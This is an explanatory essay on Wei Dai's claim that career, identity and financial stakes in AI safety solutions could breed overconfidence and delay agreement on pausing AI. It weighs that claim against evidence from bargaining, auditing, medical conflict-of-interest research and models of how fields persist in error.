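# How professional stakes in proposed solutions can hinder later agreement on slowing AI

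## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

People who build their careers on a proposed solution to a danger may come to trust it more than the evidence justifies, and may then resist later proposals to hold back from the dangerous activity itself. Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, made this argument in October 2025 in a comment under an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill. MacAskill wanted many more people to work on the problems that advanced AI will bring. Dai feared that such a movement, if its founders built it the wrong way, would make it harder to agree later to pause AI development.

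*Timeline of AI safety* defines AI safety as the field that tries to reduce risks from AI. Safety researchers work both inside and outside the companies that build advanced AI. Much of their technical work concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what its designers intend. One alignment technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, adjusts a language model according to people's judgements of its answers. The blogger henryaj points out in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that this technique is also the step that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. The same piece of work can therefore be both a safety method and a commercial product.

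A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace of advanced AI development. A pause is a slowdown that temporarily halts a defined kind of development, such as all training of models above a certain size. A company can hold back its own next model, but its rivals may carry on. A government can restrict only the companies within its reach, so stopping everyone takes an international agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, made such an agreement its main policy goal (MIRI 2024). It wants the major governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better and can keep them out of malicious or careless hands. If the political will for that is missing, MIRI would settle for an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if governments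 later decide they must.

A pause also needs an end, and MIRI admits that regulators may find it hard to tell when it is safe to resume. Dai favours a pause but raises the same problem in *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), where he asks, "Pause until when, and for what purpose?" He answers that humans are currently too flawed to build very powerful AI, so a pause would have to be used to correct those flaws. Whatever the condition for ending a pause, officials would have to ask experts whether the world had met it.

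### MacAskill's proposal and Dai's reply

MacAskill helped found effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good and then do it. In autumn 2025, he thought the movement had lost its direction. Some members thought its time had passed, now that AI safety had its own institutions, while others wanted to return to global health and animal welfare. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) argued for a "third way", in which the movement would work on the whole transition to a society with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any cognitive task as well as a human expert. His list of causes included AI welfare (whether AI systems have interests that people ought to respect), AI-driven persuasion, the use of AI to seize power, the character AI systems should have, and the governance of outer space.

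MacAskill's rough suggestion was that about 15% of the movement's people would work mainly on causes outside the classic ones, rising to 30% or more, and that at least half would keep such a move in mind for the next few years. He thought a recruit to these areas would generally do more good than one more technical safety researcher, because the training routes into many of them hardly existed. That has begun to change. The *William MacAskill* page at Forethought, the research organisation where he works, lists papers from March 2026 on AI character and on concrete projects in "AGI preparedness".

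Dai replied that at least one of these problems probably has no acceptable solution without a long pause, and by long he meant something like several decades. His reasons differ from problem to problem. Looking after the welfare of AI systems may depend on understanding consciousness, which philosophers have found notoriously hard. Power may concentrate because of the way an economy with AGI works, in which case there may be no good remedy to find. Defending people against machine persuasion may require an account of what philosophy is and how it makes progress, which Dai calls metaphilosophy, and the record of neighbouring subjects such as metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics suggested to him that this would take decades at least. Every one of these reasons has a "may" in it. But Dai needs only one of the problems to be as hard as he fears, which makes his position easier to hold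 than it first looks. (MacAskill, who also favours slowing AI down, answered that fairly short slowdowns would bring much of the benefit.)

Dai wrote that if a movement forms around these problems and nobody says early on that they may not be solvable in time, this will feed people's tendency to be overconfident about their own ideas. It will also create a group whose "identities, livelihoods, and social status are tied up with" having good solutions, or what they think are good solutions. This will make it harder to build agreement that a pause is desirable.

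Dai predicts that agreement will be harder, but not impossible, and only if people build the movement without the early warning. He did not ask anyone to avoid working on the problems.

MacAskill had already warned, in a comment under his own essay, that social movements tend to "ossify" around old priorities, as environmentalists did in opposing nuclear power, and that effective altruism should expect the same for structural reasons. He was worried about attachment to a fixed list of causes, but Dai's similar concern would apply even if the whole list changed, because people who take up a new problem can become just as attached to their solution within a few years.

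### The complaint about early AI safety

Dai also copied his comment to LessWrong, a forum where much of AI risk is discussed, and added a complaint at the start. He wrote that early AI safety people had ignored or understated the possibility that nobody could solve alignment in time without a long pause. Some of them later changed their minds about pausing. Because they did not publicly acknowledge their earlier mistake, Dai held them partly responsible for others repeating it, and he cited MacAskill's essay as an example of this repetition.

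Other insiders remember the same neglect. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes a notable lack of interest in slowing down among safety people, but cautions that this was one person's view of a large community. *Our current big stupid* recalls that asking governments to outlaw dangerous AI seemed "gauche", so the field was unprepared when the public turned out to be fairly receptive. The neglect seems real, but it is less clear that professional stakes caused it. The same silence could have come from embarrassment or from fear of losing an arms race, an objection to slowing down that AI Impacts discusses, and neither of these is a stake in a solution.

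MIRI's history does not fit Dai's claim easily. Its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Around 2003 it dropped that assumption and turned to alignment. It began a programme of engineering-heavy research in 2017, and by the end of 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, had written that the programme had "largely failed". In 2023 it began to prioritise policy and public communication over research. By its own account, MIRI had long placed more hope in a technical solution than in a treaty, despite the lack of technical progress, because the obstacles to a treaty were so obvious. It then became less hopeful of finding a technical solution in time, and it also found officials and the public more willing to listen than it had expected.

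MIRI, with a reputation of some twenty years in alignment research, came to advocate a halt and said openly that its main research effort had not worked. Its stake did not prevent this change but may have delayed it. Dai's argument requires only a delay, but readers cannot tell from MIRI's account whether the stake caused one or MIRI was honestly waiting for better evidence.

### What counts as a stake

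In this argument, a proposed solution is a method or research approach that someone offers as a way to make a danger acceptable without giving up the activity that causes it. A stake is anything a person could lose if others judge that solution inadequate. The obvious stakes are income, shares and research funding, and they can be large. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* puts starting pay for technical safety research at some employers on the order of $1 million a year, including equity, and describes the work as exciting and high-status. It says that public campaigning pays much less and attracts "a lot more hate".

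Part of that difference comes from status, skills and identity rather than money. Skills that took ten years to master lose much of their value when the field abandons the approach they were built for. Identity may be the hardest to give up. If it turns out that nobody can make AI safe soon, a researcher who thinks of herself as one of the people making it safe has to revise her view of herself as well as her forecast.

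There is reason to expect these stakes to influence people as much as financial ones do. Shares appear on disclosure forms, so colleagues can discount what a shareholder tells them, but few forms cover how much of someone's self-respect rests on a research programme. Professional stakes are also harder to give up. MacAskill mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who gave up a large part of his family's wealth to be free to speak, but nobody can give up a reputation or training in a single decision like that.

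Dai offers himself as an example. He opposed the early plan, associated with MIRI, of racing to build a safe AI before anyone built an unsafe one. He later wrote that he had perhaps not argued hard enough against it, because he benefited from the recognition he received: the community around the plan took his ideas on decision theory seriously and treated them as central to the problem.

### What the claim does not say

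The mechanism Dai has in mind does not require dishonesty. People can in good faith weigh evidence so that it favours the conclusion they want, usually without noticing, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Dai had already applied the same suspicion to himself in 2012, in *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)*. He noticed that the people who opposed MIRI's plan to build a "Friendly AI" could not agree on what to do instead. Some favoured computer security, some better laws, and others the uploading of human minds. He suspected that most of these preferences, including his own, had unflattering explanations, and concluded that he could not trust any of the critics. By the same reasoning, people who campaign for a pause deserve scrutiny too, because they also have jobs and reputations that depend on being right.

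Dai's claim also differs from the familiar charge that industry buys its results. When a drug company pays for a trial of its own drug, the investigators have a conflict of interest because a secondary interest, usually money, could sway their professional judgement. Some safety researchers are in that position. But Dai was writing about a movement of altruists going into areas that had almost no employers, and his worry would apply to them even if no company ever paid them. The difference matters for remedies because disclosure rules and independent funding address the influence of money but not that of identity.

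The argument also gives no reason to think that safety research is useless. A method that halves a risk is well worth having, even if someone who believes it removes the risk is overconfident. Dai's 2026 list of human failings includes proposing partial solutions too optimistically, such as assuming that AI systems would be safe because they are aligned to humans. He objects to the idea that this alignment would be enough. An inventor's strong desire for a method to work is a reason to recheck the evidence, but it isn't evidence that the method fails.

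### The four steps

Dai's comment packs the whole argument into one long sentence. Taken apart, it has four steps:

1. People acquire stakes in a solution.
2. The stakes make them overconfident.
3. Their confidence reaches those who decide.
4. It delays or blocks a cautious decision.

We can check fairly easily whether people have acquired stakes. Payrolls, grants, shareholdings and career histories show who depends on what, and surveys can identify some of the stakes those records miss. This step of the argument would fail if people moved freely from one problem to the next, as MacAskill hopes effective altruists will.

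Showing that stakes cause overconfidence is much harder. Overconfidence here means being more certain that a solution will work than the evidence supports, so a test needs some measure of what the evidence supports, and it needs to compare people with and without a stake who are looking at the same evidence. Even a clear difference between the two groups could mislead, because people who already believe in an approach are the most likely to go and work on it. The cleanest test would assign stakes at random. In later writing, Dai also treats misplaced confidence in philosophy and strategy as a failing of people in general. If everyone is already overconfident, a test would have to measure how much a stake adds.

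Dai's history contains a small piece of evidence against the claim. In the 2012 post he observed that he tended to start out too optimistic about a technology and grow more pessimistic as he learned the details. He gave up on the cypherpunk programme of using cryptography to change society after inventing some key pieces of the technology himself, even though an inventor has about as direct a stake as anyone can have. Dai has since credited his self-doubt to cryptography, where somebody soon finds the flaw in an idea that its author thought secure. If he is right, the effect of a stake may depend heavily on how quickly a field exposes its members' errors. Errors in solutions to the dangers of AI systems that do not yet exist could come to light very late.

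Researchers' overconfidence can harm policy only if it reaches policymakers. Showing that it does would require records of who advised them, what the advisers said and whether the policymakers relied on it. Policymakers do ask for such judgments. MIRI's chief executive recounts that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened a 2023 US Senate forum on AI by asking attendees for their probability of a doomsday scenario, while senators and their staff took notes. An attendee's professional stakes can bias such an estimate in either direction.

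Evidence for the last step has to come from cases in which somebody proposed to stop or hold back and people with a stake in carrying on resisted. It also has to show that their resistance made a difference, because commercial rivalry, fear of a foreign competitor or public indifference might have kept the activity going anyway. One reader of the LessWrong copy made this objection most bluntly, replying that no pause of useful length is coming, whatever people have invested in. If so, there is no decision for anyone's stakes to block. The events of 2026, when a slowdown came under serious discussion inside the AI companies, bear on this more directly than any historical parallel.

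The whole sequence is less likely to hold than any single step in it. If each of the four steps had a 70% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all four would hold in about one case in four (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). That would still be quite worrying for a decision that might matter as much as a pause in AI development. The estimate depends most on the least certain step, which at the outset is the one from having a stake to being overconfident.

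## Do stakes change what experts conclude, and by how much?

Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have randomly assigned stakes to people to test whether those stakes bias their judgement, usually using invented cases and prizes of a few dollars.

### Taking sides in a lawsuit

In the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues asked pairs of students to settle a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. Both students read the same file on the traffic accident, and the experimenters randomly assigned them to opposite sides. Before bargaining, each student privately guessed what a judge had awarded after reading the same file, and earned a bonus if the guess was close. The pair then had half an hour to agree on a sum. Delay cost them both money, and if they failed to agree, the judge's award applied.

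Plaintiffs expected more from the judge than defendants did, even though an unbiased guess would have earned them the most. A 1995 experiment varied when students learned their roles. When students learned their side before reading the case file, the two sides' guesses differed by about $18,600 on average, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned it after reading, the gap shrank to about $6,900 and 6% of pairs failed to settle. Both groups had the same facts and incentives when they guessed, so the difference must have come from how they read the file. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) therefore attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information.

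The failed settlements also bear on the last step of Dai's argument. Bargainers who could both have gained from a deal missed it because each expected a neutral judge to take their side. *Debiasing Biased Litigants* (1997) describes this bias as a cause of failed settlements, and Babcock and Loewenstein report that bargainers settle more often when an experimenter reduces it. The two also studied real pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, where each side cites comparable districts. The districts the unions listed had higher salaries than those the boards listed. Unlike the students, these negotiators were not randomly assigned to their sides, but their choices also favored their own side.

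### Auditors and their clients

Auditors check whether a company's accounts follow the rules, and that company usually pays them. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that professionals in this position often do not realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this on 139 auditors from one of the four biggest American accounting firms. Each auditor read five short cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for a potential outside investor. Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

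The gap of eight percentage points is not large, at a little over a third of a standard deviation among individual auditors. But the stake was very weak, just a line on a questionnaire about an imaginary client. The auditors also had reasons to guard against bias. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, a firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

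The statistical evidence for this result is not very strong. If the role made no difference, a gap this large would still appear about one time in 27. When the same auditors also put their own values on the disputed items, the two groups differed in the expected direction, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Moore and colleagues found a much bigger effect among paid volunteers, who negotiated the sale of an imaginary company in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenter a valuation that the clients would never see. They earned extra money if it came within $3 million of $14 million, the value that eight professors of accounting and finance had given the company. Even with that incentive, the agents could not set their partisanship aside. The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on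 average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

The agents acknowledged some bias, rating their own at 4.6 on average on a scale from 0 to 10. But the buyers' agents believed their role had lowered their valuations by only $0.13 million, when their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

The form of payment made no detectable difference to the agents' bias. Some agents received a fixed fee, some shared in their client's gains and some hoped for further business from the client. With only about nine agents in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. But having a client was enough by itself to bias the agents, since those on a fixed fee favoured their clients despite gaining nothing by it. Dai's worry applies to altruists whom no company pays only if people can be biased without a financial incentive.

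A later run with 112 new volunteers comes closer to measuring overconfidence. Moore and colleagues let the agents bet on their own accuracy, and 57% bet that their private valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors', but only 25% of the valuations were. The agents were clearly overconfident, but it is harder to say that their stake was the cause. Every agent had a side, so there was no neutral group for comparison, and agents who got to know their client personally bet no more often than agents who never met theirs. People with nothing at stake are often overconfident too. Because sides were assigned at random, we can tell why the agents erred in the direction they did, but not how much of their overconfidence they would have had anyway.

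### How a wish affects reasoning

The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the standard account of motivated reasoning in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). In her view, people who want to reach a certain conclusion still try to be rational and build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, but what they want affects which memories they search and how hard they scrutinise an unwelcome study. Because each step feels like ordinary thinking, they end up convinced that they were objective. In an earlier experiment by Kunda, students read an article linking caffeine to a disease that affects women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little. Among men, who were not at risk, coffee drinking made no difference.

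Kunda also argued that people can believe what they want only as far as they can build a respectable case for it. The auditors illustrate this, because even those working for the company rejected its accounts about seven times in ten. Their role seems to have changed only some borderline verdicts. If Kunda is right, a stake in a method has little effect on experts' conclusions once the method has publicly failed, and the most effect when the evidence is thin or ambiguous.

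### Standing by one's own decision

A past decision can also be a stake, since a person who admits having decided wrongly loses some pride and perhaps some reputation. Barry Staw tested this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) with 240 students who played a company's finance officer. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research and development. Others learned that a different officer had already made that choice. All then saw five years of imaginary results and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

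The students whose own choice had gone badly gave it 64.8% of the new money, while those whose choice had gone well gave it 46.0%. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. Staw argued that people invest more in a failing decision to justify having made it.

The result has held up badly in that form. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, moved the scenario to advertising and product design and ran seven comparisons with 365 students. In five of the seven, students gave less to a failing choice than to a successful one. They also pointed out that students in Staw's original study never had enough information to work out which division deserved the money, so nobody can say that those who stuck with the failing division made a mistake.

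Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the experiment in Polish with 365 participants. Having made the first decision themselves did not change how people divided the money, and they gave more to the division that was doing better.

*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered study of 400 online participants. People who had made the first choice themselves gave it more of the new money than people who had inherited it, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, which is close to Staw's original figure. When the choice had failed, the people responsible for it gave it $8.4 million of the $20 million, and the others gave it $7.0 million. But even the people responsible gave less to a failed choice than to a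 successful one, which received $11.5 million from them.

This is easier to believe than Staw's version. People favour their own decisions somewhat but also respond to bad news. This suggests that researchers with a stake in a failing approach would be late to abandon it. That is a weaker prediction than that they would put more effort into it, but Dai's argument requires only a delay.

The wider literature on escalation, which includes more than 160 studies, links persistence to the money and time people have already spent. In questionnaire experiments from the 1980s, people who had already put money into a project rated its chance of success higher than people who had not. Reputation also seems to matter. In more recent experiments, overconfident people were more likely than others to persist with a failing course if they had to decide in public, but not if they decided in private.

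### What the medical record adds

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how a stake affects a professional over a career. Medicine has the best records for that, because researchers disclose the funding of most clinical trials and many guideline panels list their members' financial ties. Reviewers can therefore compare the conclusions of people with and without a stake in the answer.

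Reviewers usually express the difference as a relative risk. This is the share of favourable conclusions among people with the interest, divided by the share among people without it, so that a value of 1 means no difference. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials* gives figures for a worked example. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* compares trials that industry alone had paid for with trials that had mixed funding. Of the first group, 279 out of 303 favoured the sponsor's product, and of the second, 85 out of 106:

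(279 ÷ 303) ÷ (85 ÷ 106) ≈ 0.921 ÷ 0.802 ≈ 1.15

Trials with only industry money favoured the sponsor about 15% more often than trials with mixed funding. The paper reports an odds ratio of 2.9 for the same trials, which sounds much larger. An odds ratio divides the favourable trials in each group by the unfavourable ones (279 to 24, and 85 to 21) before comparing the groups, and it grows large when nearly every trial is favourable. The relative risk, 1.15 here, can by contrast understate a difference when most trials are favourable. Because four in five mixed-funding trials already favoured the sponsor, it could not have risen above 1.25 even if every industry-funded trial had done so.

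Andreas Lundh and colleagues published the main review of drug and device sponsorship in 2017 for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. As *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* recounts, it drew on 75 studies that compared more than 8,000 trials. Trials with a manufacturer's sponsorship reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as other trials and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. The conclusions in sponsored papers were also less likely to agree with the results in the same papers, which looks like bias in interpretation. On the standard checks of method, however, the sponsored trials did no worse than the others. (Researchers have made similar comparisons for food companies.)

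Advice to doctors shows about the same tilt as the trials. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) looked at guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews. Across 21 studies, authors with financial conflicts of interest recommended a drug or device 1.26 times as often as authors without them (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44). For guidelines alone the estimate was also 1.26, but the interval ran from 0.93 to 1.69. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* notes that this range includes no effect, and treats the influence of conflicts on guidelines as still uncertain.

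Nearly all of this research is about money. *Conflict of Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2011) reviewed the work on guidelines and found 12 studies, all of them about financial relationships. In 2012, Susan Norris and other colleagues tried to fill the gap by looking at professional specialty. They took 12 guidelines on whether women in their forties should have routine mammograms, the X-ray scans that radiologists read. A radiologist's income, skills and standing all depend on such scans.

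Panels that included a radiologist recommended routine screening about twice as often as panels without one. This is the largest effect in any of these medical comparisons, but also the least certain, because there were so few guidelines that the confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 4.77. Radiologists might also recommend screening more often because they know more about what mammograms can detect. In the Cochrane version of their review, Nejstgaard and colleagues conclude that it is uncertain whether non-financial conflicts affect recommendations.

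Psychotherapy research has better evidence on stakes other than money. Many trials compare two therapies, and the researcher running the trial often developed or trained in one of them. Psychologists call this attachment researcher allegiance. Thomas Munder and colleagues combined 30 meta-analyses in 2013 and found a correlation of about 0.26 between a researcher's allegiance and the trial's result. Allegiance is therefore associated with about 7% of the variation in results (0.26² ≈ 0.07). Because the differences between established therapies are often small, an effect of this size could determine which one appears to work better.

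Reviewers often infer allegiance from the published paper, for instance from how warmly the introduction describes one of the therapies. But authors may write that introduction after seeing the results, in which case the results caused some of the apparent allegiance.

### Which came first, the stake or the belief?

People may have formed their beliefs before they acquired a stake, which would explain all of the medical findings even if stakes had no effect on what they concluded. A drug company may pay mostly for trials of drugs that it has good reason to think will work. Doctors who are impressed by imaging are more likely to become radiologists, and a psychologist may devote a career to a therapy because she watched it help people. Nejstgaard and colleagues warn about this general kind of confounding in the studies they pooled.

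The lawsuit and auditing experiments are strong evidence despite their small scale because participants were randomly assigned their roles. This rules out the innocent explanation that people chose the side they already agreed with.

Drug companies cannot be randomly assigned to drugs, but researchers can compare trials of the same drugs with different sponsors. Stephan Heres and colleagues did this in 2006 with trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs against each other. In 90% of the trials sponsored by a manufacturer, the overall result favoured that manufacturer's drug. Depending on the sponsor, olanzapine beat risperidone, risperidone beat quetiapine, and quetiapine beat olanzapine, so the sponsors' drugs cannot all have been better.

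The economist Tamar Oostrom (2024) applied the same idea more rigorously in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. A drug looked about 0.15 standard deviations more effective when its manufacturer paid for the trial.

Oostrom's result is strong evidence that sponsorship changes the published record, but much weaker evidence that it changes anyone's beliefs. She found signs that part of the gap came from unfavourable trials going unpublished. A company can withhold a trial while knowing exactly what it showed, and it can also choose a weak dose of the rival drug. Dai's argument is about people who are sincerely overconfident, so sponsorship studies can make it look better supported than it is, even when they are right that sponsorship caused the difference.

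A study that followed the same people over time and recorded their beliefs before and after they acquired a stake would fit Dai's claim better. An even better study would use cases where luck decides who acquires the stake. For example, a funding agency might have two proposals of equal merit and money for only one, and a researcher could ask both applicants some years later how promising they think the approach is. If the winner had become more optimistic than the loser while both had access to the same results, the difference would be hard to attribute to self-selection. But the winner would also have learned more about the approach by working on it, so the comparison would still need an outside standard of what the evidence supports.

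Optimism that comes from self-selection can still mislead officials. Suppose a hundred people assess a new method, their estimates of its chances scatter around the correct figure, and the most hopeful twenty go to work on it. Those twenty will be too optimistic on average, although none of them reasoned badly or was influenced by a stake. An official who consults only the people working on the method will hear an inflated estimate, as Dai fears. Removing their stakes would not make their estimates more accurate, but asking some of the eighty who stayed away would help.

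### How far does this support the second step?

It is fairly well established that a stake can bias people's judgement in favour of their own interests. The lawsuit and auditing experiments assigned stakes at random, and in the lawsuit and company-sale studies the bias persisted even when participants were paid to be accurate. A reasonable estimate of the chance that stakes bias experts at least somewhat is well above 70%.

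In the medical reviews, people with a financial interest reach the favourable conclusion roughly 1.2 to 1.35 times as often as people without one, though selection or unpublished trials probably explain some of that difference. As a rough guide, if a relative risk of 1.26 also applied to verdicts on a safety method, about 63% of experts with a stake would call the method adequate when half of disinterested experts would. If only one in ten disinterested experts would, the figure would be about 13%. A bias of this size can turn an evenly divided panel into a comfortable majority, but it cannot produce a majority for a method that almost all disinterested experts reject. Disinterested experts are likely to be divided on whether a technique will work on AI systems that do not yet exist.

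The evidence is thinnest for the stakes that worry Dai most. For identity, status and hard-won skills, it consists of a psychotherapy correlation based on a doubtful measure, a dozen mammography guidelines, and volunteers who became loyal to a client in a single session. A stake held for twenty years could have a much stronger effect than that, or a weaker one, since people with long careers have more experience of being wrong and more colleagues willing to tell them so. The effect would depend a good deal on whether those colleagues have a stake in the same solution.

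## How can a whole field stay wrong when its members are honest?

Colleagues can catch a researcher's mistakes only if some of them see the problem differently, and a field's established members decide who their colleagues will be. They train students, review papers, sit on grant panels and choose who gets permanent jobs, and they tend to think better of work that shares their assumptions. Akerlof and Michaillat (2018), in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, cite evidence of this favouritism at every stage of academic life, from conference invitations to honours. Even a trivial difference between groups can trigger favouritism. In one classic experiment, boys favoured their own group after researchers merely told them which of two painters, Klee or Kandinsky, they preferred.

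An assessor who favours familiar work may sincerely find it more convincing. One such judgement does little harm, but assessors across a field make thousands of them, and the people they select go on to judge the next generation.

### How promotion can keep a worse theory alive

The economists George Akerlof and Pascal Michaillat built a model of this process. Two paradigms, or frameworks of assumptions and methods, compete within a field. One describes the world better, but nobody knows which. Senior scientists train students, who adopt their teacher's paradigm and keep it for life. A randomly chosen senior scientist later decides whether each student gets tenure, a permanent post. Students from the better paradigm do better work on average, but luck and skill also matter, so some of them fail and some of their rivals pass. Assessors from both paradigms are equally biased towards candidates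 who share their own.

If σ is the share of senior scientists who hold the better paradigm, it changes at the rate

dσ/dt = λ × σ × (1 − σ) × J

Here λ is the rate at which each senior scientist trains new candidates. J is the chance that a candidate from the better paradigm gets tenure, minus the chance for a candidate from the worse one. Retirement cancels out because scientists in both paradigms retire at the same rate. The other terms are never negative, so the better paradigm gains ground when J is positive and loses it when J is negative.

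Suppose that unbiased assessors would give tenure to 50% of candidates from the better paradigm and 40% from the worse. Now let assessors pass their own side 1.2 times as often as that, and the other side 0.8 times as often. A candidate from the better paradigm then has a 60% chance with a sympathetic assessor and 40% with a hostile one. For a candidate from the worse paradigm, the chances are 48% and 32%. If only one senior scientist in ten holds the better paradigm, the overall chances are:

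- better paradigm: 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 40% = 42.0%
- worse paradigm: 0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 48% = 46.4%

J is −0.044, so the better paradigm shrinks. As it does, its candidates face even more hostile assessors. If it had started with 30% of senior scientists, its candidates would have had a 46.0% chance of success, against 43.2% for their rivals, and it would eventually have taken over. The tipping point is about 22% of senior scientists. Below that, the better paradigm dies out even though its followers do better work and are no more biased than their rivals.

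The bias in this example is about as large as the one in the medical reviews. It would have little effect on a single lopsided vote, but over many rounds of hiring it can leave a field with few people who would vote against a poor method.

But this takes a long time. If each senior scientist puts forward one candidate every two years, the better paradigm needs about 28 years to fall from 10% of the field to 5%. Tenure decisions alone could hardly have had this effect in a field as young as AI alignment. Akerlof and Michaillat suggest that their model could also describe hiring, grants and publication. Some of these decisions are made much more often than tenure decisions.

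### Why weak tests matter most

The power of a statistical test is the probability that it rejects a hypothesis that is in fact false. A drug trial with 80% power, for example, will miss a real effect of the expected size one time in five. Akerlof and Michaillat use the word in a similar way for a whole field: power is the chance that an unbiased assessor would turn down a candidate from the worse paradigm. In the example above it was 60%. Keeping the same bias, and still assuming that unbiased assessors reject half the candidates from the better paradigm, their formula gives these tipping points:

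| Power | Share the better paradigm must start above to win |
|---|---|
| 52% | 45% |
| 55% | 37% |
| 60% | 22% |
| 65% | 6% |
| 67% or more | any share at all |

Somewhat better evidence can therefore correct a field's mistake. If one scientist in ten holds the better paradigm, power has to rise only from 60% to about 64% for that paradigm to start spreading. Reducing the bias would also work, since at 60% power a bias of 11% or less does no lasting harm. But where the evidence hardly separates the two theories, even a very small bias lets the initial majority win, whether or not it is right. Ioannidis (2005) similarly argued in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* that single published findings may simply measure the prevailing bias in fields with small studies, small effects and flexible methods.

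Power can be low because nobody has a decisive test. Few astronomers accepted that the Earth moves until Galileo observed the moons of Jupiter and the phases of Venus through his telescope, more than sixty years after Copernicus published his theory. Power can also be low because a profession has the evidence but promotes people on other grounds, as American breast surgeons did. In 1961 George Crile published figures showing that radical mastectomy, a disfiguring operation, saved no more lives than much smaller ones. Surgeons still used it in 86% of breast cancer operations in 1968. A large randomised trial began more than ten years after Crile published his figures, against fierce opposition from leading cancer surgeons, and confirmed his result in 1981. Trainees had to show they could perform the radical operation to become surgeons, so everyone senior enough to judge it had spent years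 mastering it.

The mastectomy case fits Dai's worry about hard-won skills, although Akerlof and Michaillat put more weight on surgeons' faith in their own clinical experience. They chose their four historical cases to illustrate the model, so the cases cannot show how often fields get stuck. The model also assumes that scientists never change sides, which is too strong. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) notes that researchers have found little evidence that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than novices do. A worse theory would be harder to sustain if its followers could be persuaded to drop it. The model is best read as showing that a small bias is enough to trap a field when tests are weak, not that any particular field is trapped.

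### Funding people who already agree

A funder can shift a field without changing anyone's mind. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) uses the example of drugs that doctors once gave to suppress irregular heartbeats. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about how to test these drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard thought the drugs could be dangerous and counted deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle counted irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good.

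Manufacturers of heart drugs funded researchers who judged the drugs by counting heartbeats. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth recommended much the same methods before and after he took industry money. With generous funding, researchers like him published many papers, wrote textbooks and sat on the government's advisory panels, and their measure became standard even among cardiologists with no industry money. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs sharply increased the risk of death. By then the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands. Many of the industry-funded researchers had helped lead the trial.

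Holman and Bruner ruled out the possibility that money had influenced these researchers without their noticing by simulating 20 researchers whose beliefs funding could not affect. Each chooses between giving a drug, which works 45% of the time, and withholding it, which works 50% of the time. They run trials of whichever option they think is better, share their results and update their beliefs. Their methods differ, so the drug looks better to some than to others. Occasionally one of them leaves, and a newcomer copies the methods of someone still in the field, most often someone who runs many trials.

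A company then pays for extra trials by anyone whose method overstates the drug's benefit by more than, say, three percentage points. These researchers supply more of the shared evidence and train more newcomers. The more the company spends, the less often the group settles on the right answer. If everyone starts with the same method, the company has nobody to favour, so its spending doesn't have this effect.

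Public money can make this worse. If an agency funds anyone who runs at least 75 trials a round, a researcher who can manage 60 alone qualifies when the company pays for 20 more. An equally able colleague whose method doesn't suit the company gets no public money. In the simulations, this kind of merit funding made the group less accurate, while ignoring industry-paid trials when judging merit improved accuracy. Rules for approving drugs are another defence, according to Beyermann in *Bending pharmaceutical science*, because they limit the range of methods and so give companies fewer to choose from.

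The process doesn't depend on profit, since a charity or a government would have the same effect if it funded only people whose methods it already liked. The process may not even require a funder. *The natural selection of bad science* describes a model in which laboratories that publish more produce more successors who inherit their methods, and careful work slows publication.

In Holman and Bruner's account, researchers acquire stakes because they were already confident, whereas in Dai's argument the stakes come first. The field becomes overconfident as the number of such researchers grows. Training each expert to resist bias would not prevent this, since none of them has changed their view to suit a sponsor.

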